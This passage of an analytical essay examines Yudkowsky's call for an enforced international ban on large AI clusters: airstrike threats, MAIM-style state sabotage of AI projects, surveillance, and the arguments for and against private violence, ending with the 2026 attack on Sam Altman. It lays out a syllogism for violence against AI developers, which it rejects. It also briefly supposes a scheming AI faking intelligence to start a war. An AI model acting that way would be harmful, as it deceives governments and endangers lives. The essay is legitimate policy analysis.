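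This creates a credibility problem. Suppose *p* is 3 percent. Making the threat is worth the risk, but if the target refuses, the allies would save more lives by backing down. A government that understands this may refuse. The allies could try to make retreat impossible, for instance by giving commanders standing orders to attack, but then they could not reconsider if the intelligence turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky avoids the problem only because he thinks *p* is so high that the allies should carry out the threat.

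A threat can also do harm without being carried out. The target may move its chips underground, or mistake a military exercise for the threatened attack and fire first.

### The brinkmanship objection

One critic on the EA Forum argued in 2023 that threats of this kind would fail and leave everyone in more danger. The critic imagined Xi Jinping declaring AI an imminent threat to humanity and threatening airstrikes on data centers in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1 percent. Americans would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums, from China and then from everyone else. The United States would more likely speed up its AI research, hoping to find a defense against nuclear weapons, while neglecting safety and hiding its data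 centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war.

The figure of 1 percent is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is plausible. In the example above, with *c* at 0.01, the threat requires a *p* of almost 6 percent, nearly as much as an attack without warning. If the threat also drives the site into hiding and lowers *q* to 0.2, the required *p* rises to about 14 percent, and the allies would have done better to attack without warning while they could still see the building.

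The critic accepted that the proposal could make sense for someone as certain of extinction as Yudkowsky, but addressed the objection to the many readers who were less certain. The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options. Governments could spend billions or trillions of dollars on alignment research. If a country refused to stop, they could impose sanctions or cut off its internet access and chip supply. This is a good reason to make a strike the last resort, but it leaves open what to do if the milder measures fail.

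A participant in the same discussion pointed out that most treaties don't rely on armed force. If one party cheats, the others often stop complying too, or impose economic sanctions. Responding in kind works for tariffs but would be useless here, because if Russia broke the ban by training a superintelligence, the United States could hardly punish it by training another.

The critic also feared that an AI already plotting against humanity could use the threat to start a war. It would only need to spread convincing evidence of secret clusters in Russia, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Governments can also act on false evidence without an AI's help, as they did in Iraq. If the intelligence is right only half the time, the strike in the first row is worth it only if a real cluster carries a risk of at least 12 percent, instead of 6.

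Finally, the critic imagined Uganda building an AI to find a cure for a disease and outsiders threatening to bomb it. Uganda has no nuclear weapons, so the formula gives a low expected loss for bombing it. But the formula leaves out the people killed in the strike itself and the wrong done to a country that never agreed to the rule. A coalition that relied on this formula alone would threaten weak states much more readily than strong ones, even if their AI systems were equally dangerous.

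### A coalition that includes both great powers

In the critic's scenario, one great power gave its main rival an ultimatum. The critic acknowledged that Yudkowsky wanted many countries to sign a treaty first, but argued that a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would respond to a threat just as the United States would.

A coalition that included both the United States and China would be in a much better position than China alone. Neither country could be using the ban to get ahead of the other in AI, because both would have shut down their own large clusters. A country that gave in would lose only what the United States and China had already given up, and would have less reason to fear further demands. A country that held out could not turn to one great power for protection from the other. All of this raises *c* and probably lowers *r*.

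In Yudkowsky's example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the warning goes to North Korea, which has terrified both the United States and China. Yudkowsky thought the allies should accept the risk that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with a nuclear weapon, which would make it the first to use one.

The arithmetic supports his position. If North Korea's roughly fifty bombs killed 1 percent of humanity, or 80 million people, a strike with an even chance of success would be worth the risk once *p* reached 0.2 percent. Even if the chance of nuclear retaliation were 50 percent, the threshold would be only 1 percent.

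But the chance of retaliation depends on what North Korea's leaders believe. They might think missiles aimed at a data center were the start of a war to overthrow them, and then the fear of losing everything would no longer restrain them. They could also do terrible damage without nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear reactor at Yongbyon but chose to negotiate, partly because it expected bombing to start a war that would devastate South Korea. A coalition would face the same danger, although China's participation would make it harder for North Korea to fight for long.

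The coalition reply is much weaker when the holdout is Russia, as in Yudkowsky's 2023 example. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and could survive diplomatic isolation better than North Korea. Its leaders might also see a joint American and Chinese demand as an attempt by two rivals to divide the world between themselves. Someone could therefore reasonably support threatening North Korea but oppose threatening Russia.

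### Clear warnings

Yudkowsky's main evidence that vague threats cause wars was the story that Hitler misread Britain's warnings in 1939 because he did without his diplomats' help. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that this is inaccurate. Hitler took advice from his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, whom he regarded as an expert on Britain. Ribbentrop had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. He had the German embassy in London supply Hitler with translations from the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Express*, which favored appeasement, so the British public seemed more opposed to fighting for Poland than it was.

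The correction weakens the argument, because Britain's warning was clear. On August 22, 1939, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that some people blamed the war of 1914 on Britain's failure to make its position plain, and that there would be no such misunderstanding this time. Hitler invaded Poland ten days later. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before, and an adviser had told him it would do so again. More direct wording would probably not have changed his mind.

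Yudkowsky's other example, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, fits his argument better. A week before the invasion, the American ambassador told Saddam that the United States took no position on his border dispute with Kuwait. Historians disagree about how much her statement influenced him, but he had received no warning like Chamberlain's.

A clear warning helps if the other government doesn't know what would trigger an airstrike, but it helps much less if that government knows and doesn't believe the threat. The allies could make their threat more believable by first closing their own most valuable data centers. That sacrifice would give Russia or North Korea better evidence of the allies' fear than any diplomatic note could.

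Some advocates of deterrence think precise lines are unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argued that ambiguity can be an asset. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive the attack would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid. Ambiguity is also better suited to discouraging many kinds of hostile behavior than to enforcing a ban on one activity, because the purpose of a ban is to make clear what everyone must avoid.

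### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, three people with close ties to the AI industry published a different proposal for attacking data centers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that rival states would sabotage each other's attempts to dominate the world through AI. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

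Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, so no rival could safely let another country finish building one. A worried rival would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. If every government expected this response, none would have much reason to race to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommended building data centers in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Delaney pointed out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that power supplies might also be targets.

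Yudkowsky's proposal has much in common with MAIM, including the possible destruction of a data center. But he wanted states to agree on a ban and attack only those who defied it, whereas MAIM in its simplest form requires no agreement. Each state continues its own AI research and decides for itself when a rival has become too dangerous. Yudkowsky would also intervene much earlier, when a country builds a large cluster. The example red line that Hendrycks and Khoja defended is an "intelligence recursion," in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human help.

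Critics of Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that a foreign government could tell when this line was being crossed. MIRI pointed out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over the research gradually, so a country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI called this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

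Spies could mistake a harmless project for a threat or miss a real one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) imagined American spies noticing that China was stockpiling advanced chips. Officials then ordered sabotage, but China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Spies might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. Arnold gave the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose low cost surprised American policymakers in January 2025. If each side knows that the other might attack on poor evidence, both have a reason to attack first.

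Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expected a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice. They are right that an uncontrolled race would give frightened governments the same reasons to attack. But a policy of threatening sabotage encourages governments to act on those reasons, so its supporters have to show that it would prevent more attacks than it caused.

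Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. MIRI noted that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and data centers may run equipment too varied for a single attack to disable. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. The analyst admitted the sample was small.

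In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a country that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would still be useful, because a country that ignored it would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers and might choose less dangerous research methods.

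If sabotage only delays a rival, the attacker has to threaten something worse, and the danger of nuclear war returns. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observed that the target can make threats too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than that response. Hendrycks and Khoja had treated the same policy as proof that vague threats can work, but if they can, this one might deter China from sabotaging an American project.

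*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, only ballistic missiles would be left as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja doubted that this would happen soon, because the largest data centers produce so much heat that companies can't easily bury them.

MIRI proposed moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Governments can observe both long before anyone has a superintelligence, which would give them more time to check their evidence and negotiate. This would bring MAIM much closer to Yudkowsky's ban and mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja were open to earlier lines, and expected mutual threats to lead states toward verifiable agreements.

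In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared the danger of war under several policies. They rated it high if states deterred each other by threatening sabotage, and low if states agreed to a verified worldwide halt. Both work for MIRI, which favors the halt, and the ratings are their own judgments. The low rating is believable for a halt that all the nuclear powers have joined, but it doesn't show how dangerous it would be to impose one on a nuclear power that refused.

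Others have sought stability without threatening attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposed that the great powers restrain themselves, reassure one another, and become harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, wanted to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without interrupting American progress. A country that can withstand a rival's AI has less reason to bomb it. These plans are promising if the main danger is that one government will use AI to dominate another, but they offer little protection if Yudkowsky is right that the AI would kill everyone, including its builders.

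### Whether a ban would require worldwide surveillance

A coalition must find a forbidden data center before threatening it. Haldar objected that this would require a "police state panopticon." Inspectors would have to look inside every data center, and chips would have to report suspicious work to the authorities. Since people can also train AI on ordinary processors, the police would have to monitor all computing and ban encryption. They would also have to watch every chip factory and check electricity use for signs of secret factories. Haldar expected the organization in charge to find other technologies to prohibit once it had this power.

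Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that people had said similar things about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, when some thought only a tyrannical world government could keep every country from building them. Governments slowed the weapons' spread anyway, and most people have never had to obey an order from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Haldar's own examples also weaken his argument. He praised the international effort to control nuclear weapons, which included inspections and export controls without a global police state. His other example was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. He credited them with managing without regulators, but the American government issued guidelines the following year and made compliance a condition of federal research funding.

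The nuclear comparison is most convincing for the largest clusters. Like a uranium enrichment plant, a cluster with tens of thousands of advanced chips requires rare equipment, a lot of money and a large building. Ordinary processors are so much less efficient for this work that training a leading model on them would take an even bigger site. Inspectors could watch the chip factories and the few sites able to house such clusters without reading private messages.

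But nuclear controls have been tolerable partly because the world has survived their failures. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, whereas Yudkowsky thinks one unauthorized superintelligence would be fatal. As his limit on computing power fell, inspectors would have to look for smaller, more ordinary clusters, and Haldar's description would become more accurate. A looser limit would protect privacy better, but it would leave more hidden sites, which are the hardest to destroy from the air.

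## Whether belief in extinction also justifies private violence

Yudkowsky's plan needs governments to act, and he has little faith that they will. Critics argue that if governments don't act, people who believe everyone will die have no reason to leave force to the state, and that their restraint shows they are either inconsistent or insincere.

### The argument from sincere belief

A LessWrong contributor described a friend who reasoned this way in conversation. With the third premise added from other critics, the argument runs:

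1. AI developers will build a superintelligence unless somebody stops them.
2. A superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone.
3. Governments will not stop the developers.
4. If something will kill everyone, people should do whatever they can to stop it.
5. Private violence would help to stop it.
6. Therefore, people who accept the first three premises should resort to private violence.

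The friend gave two reasons for the fifth premise: violence would make the public take the danger more seriously, and it would frighten people who work on AI into giving up. But he found the conclusion so unthinkable that he decided superintelligence must be impossible to build.

Yudkowsky mocks this kind of inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, pointing out that a fact remains true even if somebody could use it to argue for violence. An unacceptable conclusion does suggest that one of the premises is false. The friend rejected the first, although the fourth and fifth are much easier to doubt.

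Other critics use the argument as an accusation. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* claims that people who expect extinction have "no logical ceiling on justified action." It attributes this to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, and reasons that a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. It asks what these people will do if democracy proves too slow. But even a strict utilitarian accepts an extreme response only if it would reduce the harm. A reader of Yudkowsky's post answered a similar question, about what happens when the law refuses to act, with "extinction." Someone can expect extinction without believing that violence would prevent it.

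Some opponents treat the lack of violence as proof that nobody really believes in the danger. *Terrorism is bad actually*, a blog post from within the AI safety community, complains that people who say this almost never say it in good faith. Yudkowsky answers that many people in 1945 expected a nuclear war that would kill their families, but they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity. They worked to stop the weapons from spreading, because they thought that might prevent the war.

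### Whether private violence could stop superintelligence

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the fifth premise is false. He argues that unlawful violence can't save the world from AI, so nobody has to debate whether saving the world would excuse it.

Yudkowsky argues that a ban must hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in every other country too. Stopping one company or one researcher would not stop the others. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies, which would also buy the chips Google no longer wanted. No researcher holds an indispensable secret, because someone else would make the same discovery a few months later.

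Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI research with causes in which partial success helps. Preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler than it would otherwise be, but he argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, and that everyone would still die, only a little later. Research would also slow by less than 5 percent, because its speed isn't proportional to the number of people doing it.

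He uses the example of a parent whose child has cancer to show that a strong belief in a danger does not make an act useful against it. Killing puppies will not cure the child, however certain the diagnosis. Some readers thought this unfair because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the people who run AI companies are connected to AI. One suggested a parent who kills smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from coming back. This example is better because it includes the mistake an attacker is likely to make, assuming that removing someone connected with a danger removes the danger.

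The formula for the airstrike supports Yudkowsky's point. The benefit of a strike was *p* × *q*, the danger multiplied by the chance that the strike would remove it. For a private attack, *q* is close to zero, so the benefit is very small even if *p* is 1. If the attack made a treaty less likely, *q* would in effect be negative. A higher *p* would then make the attack worse, so people who are nearly certain of extinction would have the strongest reason to oppose it.

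### The value of delay

The futility argument has a gap, because Yudkowsky concedes that stopping some research would gain a little time, and that time might be valuable. One reader argued that closing Google's AI laboratory while it was in the lead could give the world several more months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. Local successes might also add up and encourage other places to follow. The reader was defending local political efforts, but someone who favored violence could make the same argument.

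Another reader replied that some local efforts help build the coalition a worldwide ban needs, while political violence hinders it. A state law on data centers, for example, gives its supporters allies and a precedent. An attack might gain some time, but that time would be much less useful. Legislators would be afraid of seeming to reward the attack, and companies would have reason to shut out their critics and treat worried employees as security risks. China's government, whose consent the treaty needs, would hardly want to negotiate over the demands of a movement it associated with terrorism.

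Yudkowsky adds that some supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent, and that they would not do this if they expected violence to hurt them. This is weaker evidence, because it shows at most what the taunters believe. A reader also pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke that made the same point as he did.

A commenter on *Terrorism is bad actually* raised a harder case, without endorsing violence. If someone thinks international cooperation is hopeless and the end is near, the commenter asked, could violence at least give their family another month or two of normal life?

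A rough calculation shows how certain this person would have to be that an attack wouldn't reduce the chance of a treaty. Suppose, very generously, that the attack was sure to delay extinction by a month, and that people alive today would live another forty years on average if extinction were prevented. A month is 1/480 of forty years, so the attack would lose more life than it gained if it lowered the chance of a treaty that prevents extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. This threshold doesn't depend on how likely extinction is without a treaty, because that probability affects the gain and the loss equally. The calculation also ignores the attack's victims. Nobody can estimate the prospects of a treaty accurately enough to rule out a loss of 0.2 points, and by Yudkowsky's argument the attack would not reliably gain the month anyway.

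The LessWrong contributor also considered whether violence on a much larger scale could succeed, and concluded that it would be harder to organize than a worldwide ban. A large conspiracy has to stay secret, the contributor argued, while supporters of a treaty can recruit openly and make progress through smaller laws.

Another defense of violence is that it brings publicity. One reader compared it to a hunger strike, which shows how seriously the striker takes the cause, and cited the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The reader thought the killing had started a debate about health insurance without being widely condemned. It did start a debate, but in an Emerson College poll that month, 68 percent of American voters called the killer's actions unacceptable. A hunger striker also risks only their own life and can stop at any time.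 And publicity would not be enough to secure the treaty, because governments would have to give up a valuable technology and trust their rivals to do the same.

### The record of violent and nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky also writes that, statistically, movements committed to nonviolence achieve their goals more often, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known evidence is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. A 2024 feature in Nature also reports that nonviolent campaigns were about twice as likely to bring down a regime, and gives the example of the protests that removed Ferdinand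 Marcos in the Philippines in 1986. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mainly to participation, because far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed group, and soldiers are less willing to fire on strikers and marchers.

These figures don't prove that violence caused the failures. Movements may take up arms because peaceful methods have already failed, so violent campaigns may start with worse odds. The dataset also used different criteria for the two kinds of campaign. Most violent ones qualified by causing at least a thousand battle deaths, and nonviolent ones by attracting at least a thousand participants. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) discusses doubts about the dataset raised by another political scientist, Alexei Anisin. One difficulty is that many campaigns fit neither category neatly, because protesters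 riot without taking up arms.

Readers of both blog posts suspected a different bias. They argued that successful violent movements shape how their history is told, so people remember their members as liberators and forget that they were terrorists. This is a fair concern about popular memory, but it affects Chenoweth and Stephan's data less because they classified campaigns by their methods. They count Algeria's war of independence, for example, as a violent success.

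Terrorist groups are a closer comparison than guerrilla armies. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the U.S. State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. The sample is biased toward failure, since a group that wins may disband or enter government before it is listed. Even so, the figure gives little support to the view that terrorism usually makes governments give way.

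Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies of protest with 4,598 participants. Most were experiments in which people read about a movement and then said whether they supported it. Nonviolence increased support by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). A randomly chosen person who read about a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than one who read about a violent movement about 57 percent of the time. The estimated effect of violence was close to zero (*d* = −0.04, with a 95 percent interval from −0.19 to 0.12). The experiments therefore give better evidence that nonviolence increases support than that violence reduces it.

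*Does Violent Protest Backfire?* proposes that violence reduces support for a group by making it seem less reasonable, so that people identify with it less. The paper tested this in an online experiment with 800 people and found that violence also increased support for the group's opponents.

What people say in an experiment may differ from how they vote. *Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) therefore reviews natural experiments, in which chance events, rather than researchers, create the groups being compared. These studies usually compare later elections in wet and dry counties, because unexpected rain keeps protesters at home for reasons unrelated to local opinion. Omar Wasow used this method to study violent protests in the 1960s and found that the protests reduced the Democratic share of the white vote by 5.6 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (roughly 0.7 to 10.4 points).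 His was the only study of violent protest among the five natural experiments in the review.

The literature review that came up in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post reached a more cautious conclusion than he did. Its author gave an 80 percent chance that violent protests don't work, a 40 percent chance that they backfire, and a 90 percent chance that peaceful protests do work. Another reader found this surprisingly confident for such poor data. The author replied that 80 or 90 percent was enough to act on but not high for a scientific question, and admitted that it would not be extraordinarily surprising if violent protests did work.

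One critic of the review thought the studies missed an important effect, because successful violent groups can intimidate people into not calling them violent. The critic also expected publication bias, since few researchers want to publish a paper showing that violence works. The experiments show some evidence of this bias. In the meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, the average effect was 0.39 in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, although the gap disappeared after they adjusted for differences between the protests.

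Some researchers do report benefits from violence. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023) argue in *Violence, What is It Good for?* that repeated waves of riots can exhaust a government's resources and its will to resist. But this depends on large crowds returning repeatedly, which one person or a small cell can't reproduce.

A more relevant case is a mostly peaceful movement with a violent fringe. PeaceWorker's *People Are in the Streets Protesting Donald Trump* concludes that such a fringe does not generally help, and that movements that succeed with one tend to do so despite it. The 2026 reviewer also guessed that a purely nonviolent movement would do best, but knew of no good direct evidence.

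None of this research covers a movement trying to persuade rival governments to ban a technology. A ban on superintelligence requires the consent of many governments, while protesters can bring down a dictator by succeeding in one country. The research supports a strong presumption against violence, and nothing in it suggests that isolated attacks would produce a treaty. But someone who opposed violence only because of this research would have to reconsider whenever a new study contradicted it.

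### Whether it would be wrong even if it worked

After Yudkowsky argued that terrorism would not save the world, some people asked whether he would support it if it did. The question exposes a weakness in that argument. If ineffectiveness is the only objection, restraint depends on whether a person who may be frightened, angry and alone calculates that violence would work. One reader thought people felt uneasy hearing a long argument that terrorism doesn't work instead of a plain statement that it is wrong, because they can't be sure where the next long argument will lead.

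Yudkowsky chose the practical argument because he thought it would reach more people. He wrote that some good people might accept an appeal to morality but others would find it unconvincing, while "It would not work" answers everyone. This is a sensible way to address someone who already believes that extinction overrides ordinary morality, but a poor reason to leave out the moral objection, especially since the public seems to care more about it. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum reports a 2019 survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Respondents strongly preferred nonviolent movements, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally better and only secondarily because they expected it to succeed.

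Yudkowsky denied that he would approve of terrorism if it were practical, and linked to his October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, where he argues that people run on "corrupted hardware." Evolution may have shaped them to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. They therefore can't trust the feeling that a harmful act is justified, because they would feel this way whether or not the act was right.

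His remedy is the seemingly paradoxical rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe." He words a similar rule to forbid cheating to seize power even when cheating *would* benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* to benefit the tribe, people would answer that in their own case the benefit was real. Such rules therefore have to apply even to people who are sure they are the exception.

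Philosophers sometimes ask whether it would be right to push one person in front of a train to save five others. Yudkowsky suggests replying that people can never be as certain of the facts as the example requires. He calls this reply a dodge, because people do sometimes face such choices. He also admits that his rule rests on consequences. He says people should follow it because those who make exceptions usually do harm, and he would not require it of an AI that could estimate consequences reliably.

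The essay therefore answers the complaint only in part. It takes the decision away from the person tempted to attack, which is much better than asking them to estimate whether an attack would work. But it still depends on a calculation about which rules serve human beings best. A critic can still ask whether the rule should give way when the stakes are as high as extinction.

High stakes are a reason to keep the rule against private violence. People who commit political murder often believe that they are saving their country or the world, so a rule that made an exception for such beliefs would restrain very few of them. *Terrorism is bad actually* similarly argues that everyone thinks their own cause is the most important, and that if they all resorted to violence, the system for settling disputes by argument would collapse. This reasoning assumes only that people are often wrong about the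 future and tend to trust their own side too much. It does not depend on Yudkowsky's evolutionary story, which one early reader dismissed as unproven.

Another objection doesn't rest on consequences. Both of the friend's reasons for violence depend on using the victim's death or injury as a message, either to alarm the public or to frighten other researchers. People have a right not to be used this way, and they don't lose it because someone else has made a prediction about their work.

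Someone who attacks an AI company's employee out of fear of superintelligence can't claim self-defense. In Locke's example, a robber on the road is attacking now, and killing him ends the attack. The person who fears superintelligence is acting on a disputed forecast, however firmly they believe it, while they can still turn to legislatures and courts. Harming the employee also wouldn't reduce the danger.

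This objection would remain even if the attack worked, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's concession that one could make a case for John Brown. Brown could see the wrong of slavery around him, but he still had to predict that a raid would help end it, and the rule against killing for the good of the tribe has no exception for that. Yudkowsky can keep the concession only by treating the rule as a very strong presumption that a visible atrocity might override when its victims have no legal remedy.

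### Whether the same rule forbids the airstrike

An airstrike that kills a night cleaner also kills an innocent person for the good of the tribe. Presidents and generals have the same corrupted hardware as everyone else, and the essay's warning about power applies especially to them. If the rule barred anyone from ever causing an innocent death, it would forbid a strike on any occupied building.

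Yudkowsky doesn't hold that view. In the 2008 essay, he observes that every legal system sets, at least implicitly, how many innocent people may be imprisoned to catch the guilty. He accepts that public institutions may impose some risk on innocent people, so he has to explain why a private person may not.

Many moral philosophers distinguish between harm that someone intends and harm that someone foresees but does not want. The airstrike is meant to destroy machines, and it would succeed just as well if the building were empty. An attack meant to terrify researchers works only if they suffer or at least fear for their lives. That difference makes the strike easier to justify than terrorism against people. But it doesn't distinguish the strike from sabotage by a private group that hopes nobody will be inside, so a defender of the treaty needs another argument to separate the two.

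A lone attacker has no procedure to make up for the unreliability of individual judgment. Before an airstrike, governments with opposing interests, such as the United States and China, would have to examine the same intelligence and agree that it showed a forbidden cluster. They would need to assign people to argue that the evidence was wrong, and they would have to warn the target and give it time to comply. These checks can fail, because officials may share the same fear or tell their leaders what they want to hear, but they still test a belief in ways that a lone attacker can't.

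The defender must also show that the strike could achieve its purpose. If a worldwide ban were in force and one country was building the only large forbidden cluster, destroying it might prevent the danger. Without such a ban, other developers would continue, and the argument that private attacks are futile would apply equally to airstrikes.

Even then, the allies would have to limit how many bystanders they were prepared to kill, including people who might die in retaliation, and use the least force that would work. A strike on a nearly empty building in a country without nuclear weapons might meet these conditions. A strike that was likely to start a nuclear war would be much harder to defend, since most of the dead would have had no part in building the data center. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly kill a bystander could still support a ban enforced in other ways, such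 as by cutting off the supply of chips or striking only after everyone had left the building.

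## Whether the author bears responsibility for later attacks

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Within days, commentators were blaming people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Some blamed Yudkowsky in particular, although his essay was three years old.

### The attack and the court cases

Surveillance cameras filmed a person throwing the bottle, which started a small fire on top of a metal gate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Police arrested him there.

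The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had traveled from Texas to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and told people there he would kill anyone inside. They say he was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document whose first part he had titled "Your Last Warning." In the document, by their account, he argued for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join him. He had emailed a version to his former college the same day.

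The two federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, two of them for attempted murder. The defendant pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, Newsday (2026) reported.

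The lawyers disagree about the defendant's state of mind. Diamond Ward, his public defender in the state case, called the attack "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he had understood his mission and pursued it diligently. By July the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Ward said that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As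 of that July appearance, no court had made any finding about what he did or why.

Police were also considering whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

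The second of the two attacks that many commentators described may not have been an attack. On April 12, someone fired a shot from a moving car near Altman's house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly and doesn't imply a target. The Dossier treated the shot as another attempt on Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

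### The evidence of a link to the essay

Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the court coverage shows that Moreno-Gama read or relied on the TIME essay. This doesn't prove that he never saw it, since prosecutors can prove arson and attempted murder without tracing where a defendant got his ideas. More may come out at a trial.

Moreno-Gama's connection to the wider movement is better documented. He belonged to the public chat server on Discord run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Shapira, a member of PauseAI, said that Moreno-Gama had posted about thirty messages. Shapira said he didn't remember the exact words, but that some were along the lines of "There's not much we can do" and "I might take matters into my own hands." Other members answered that this was not what the group did.

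Prosecutors also say that Moreno-Gama wrote of "our impending extinction." Few people have done more than Yudkowsky to spread that idea, so it probably reached Moreno-Gama partly through him, even if indirectly. But being influenced by the warning is different from being influenced by the sentence about airstrikes. In that sentence, Yudkowsky asked governments to destroy a data center if a country defied a ban. In the document, Moreno-Gama allegedly asked individuals to kill executives and investors, which is a different kind of act.

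Daniel Moreno-Gama is known to have borrowed language from only one text, Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. According to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026), he called himself "butlerian_jihadist" on Instagram, after the novel's war against thinking machines.

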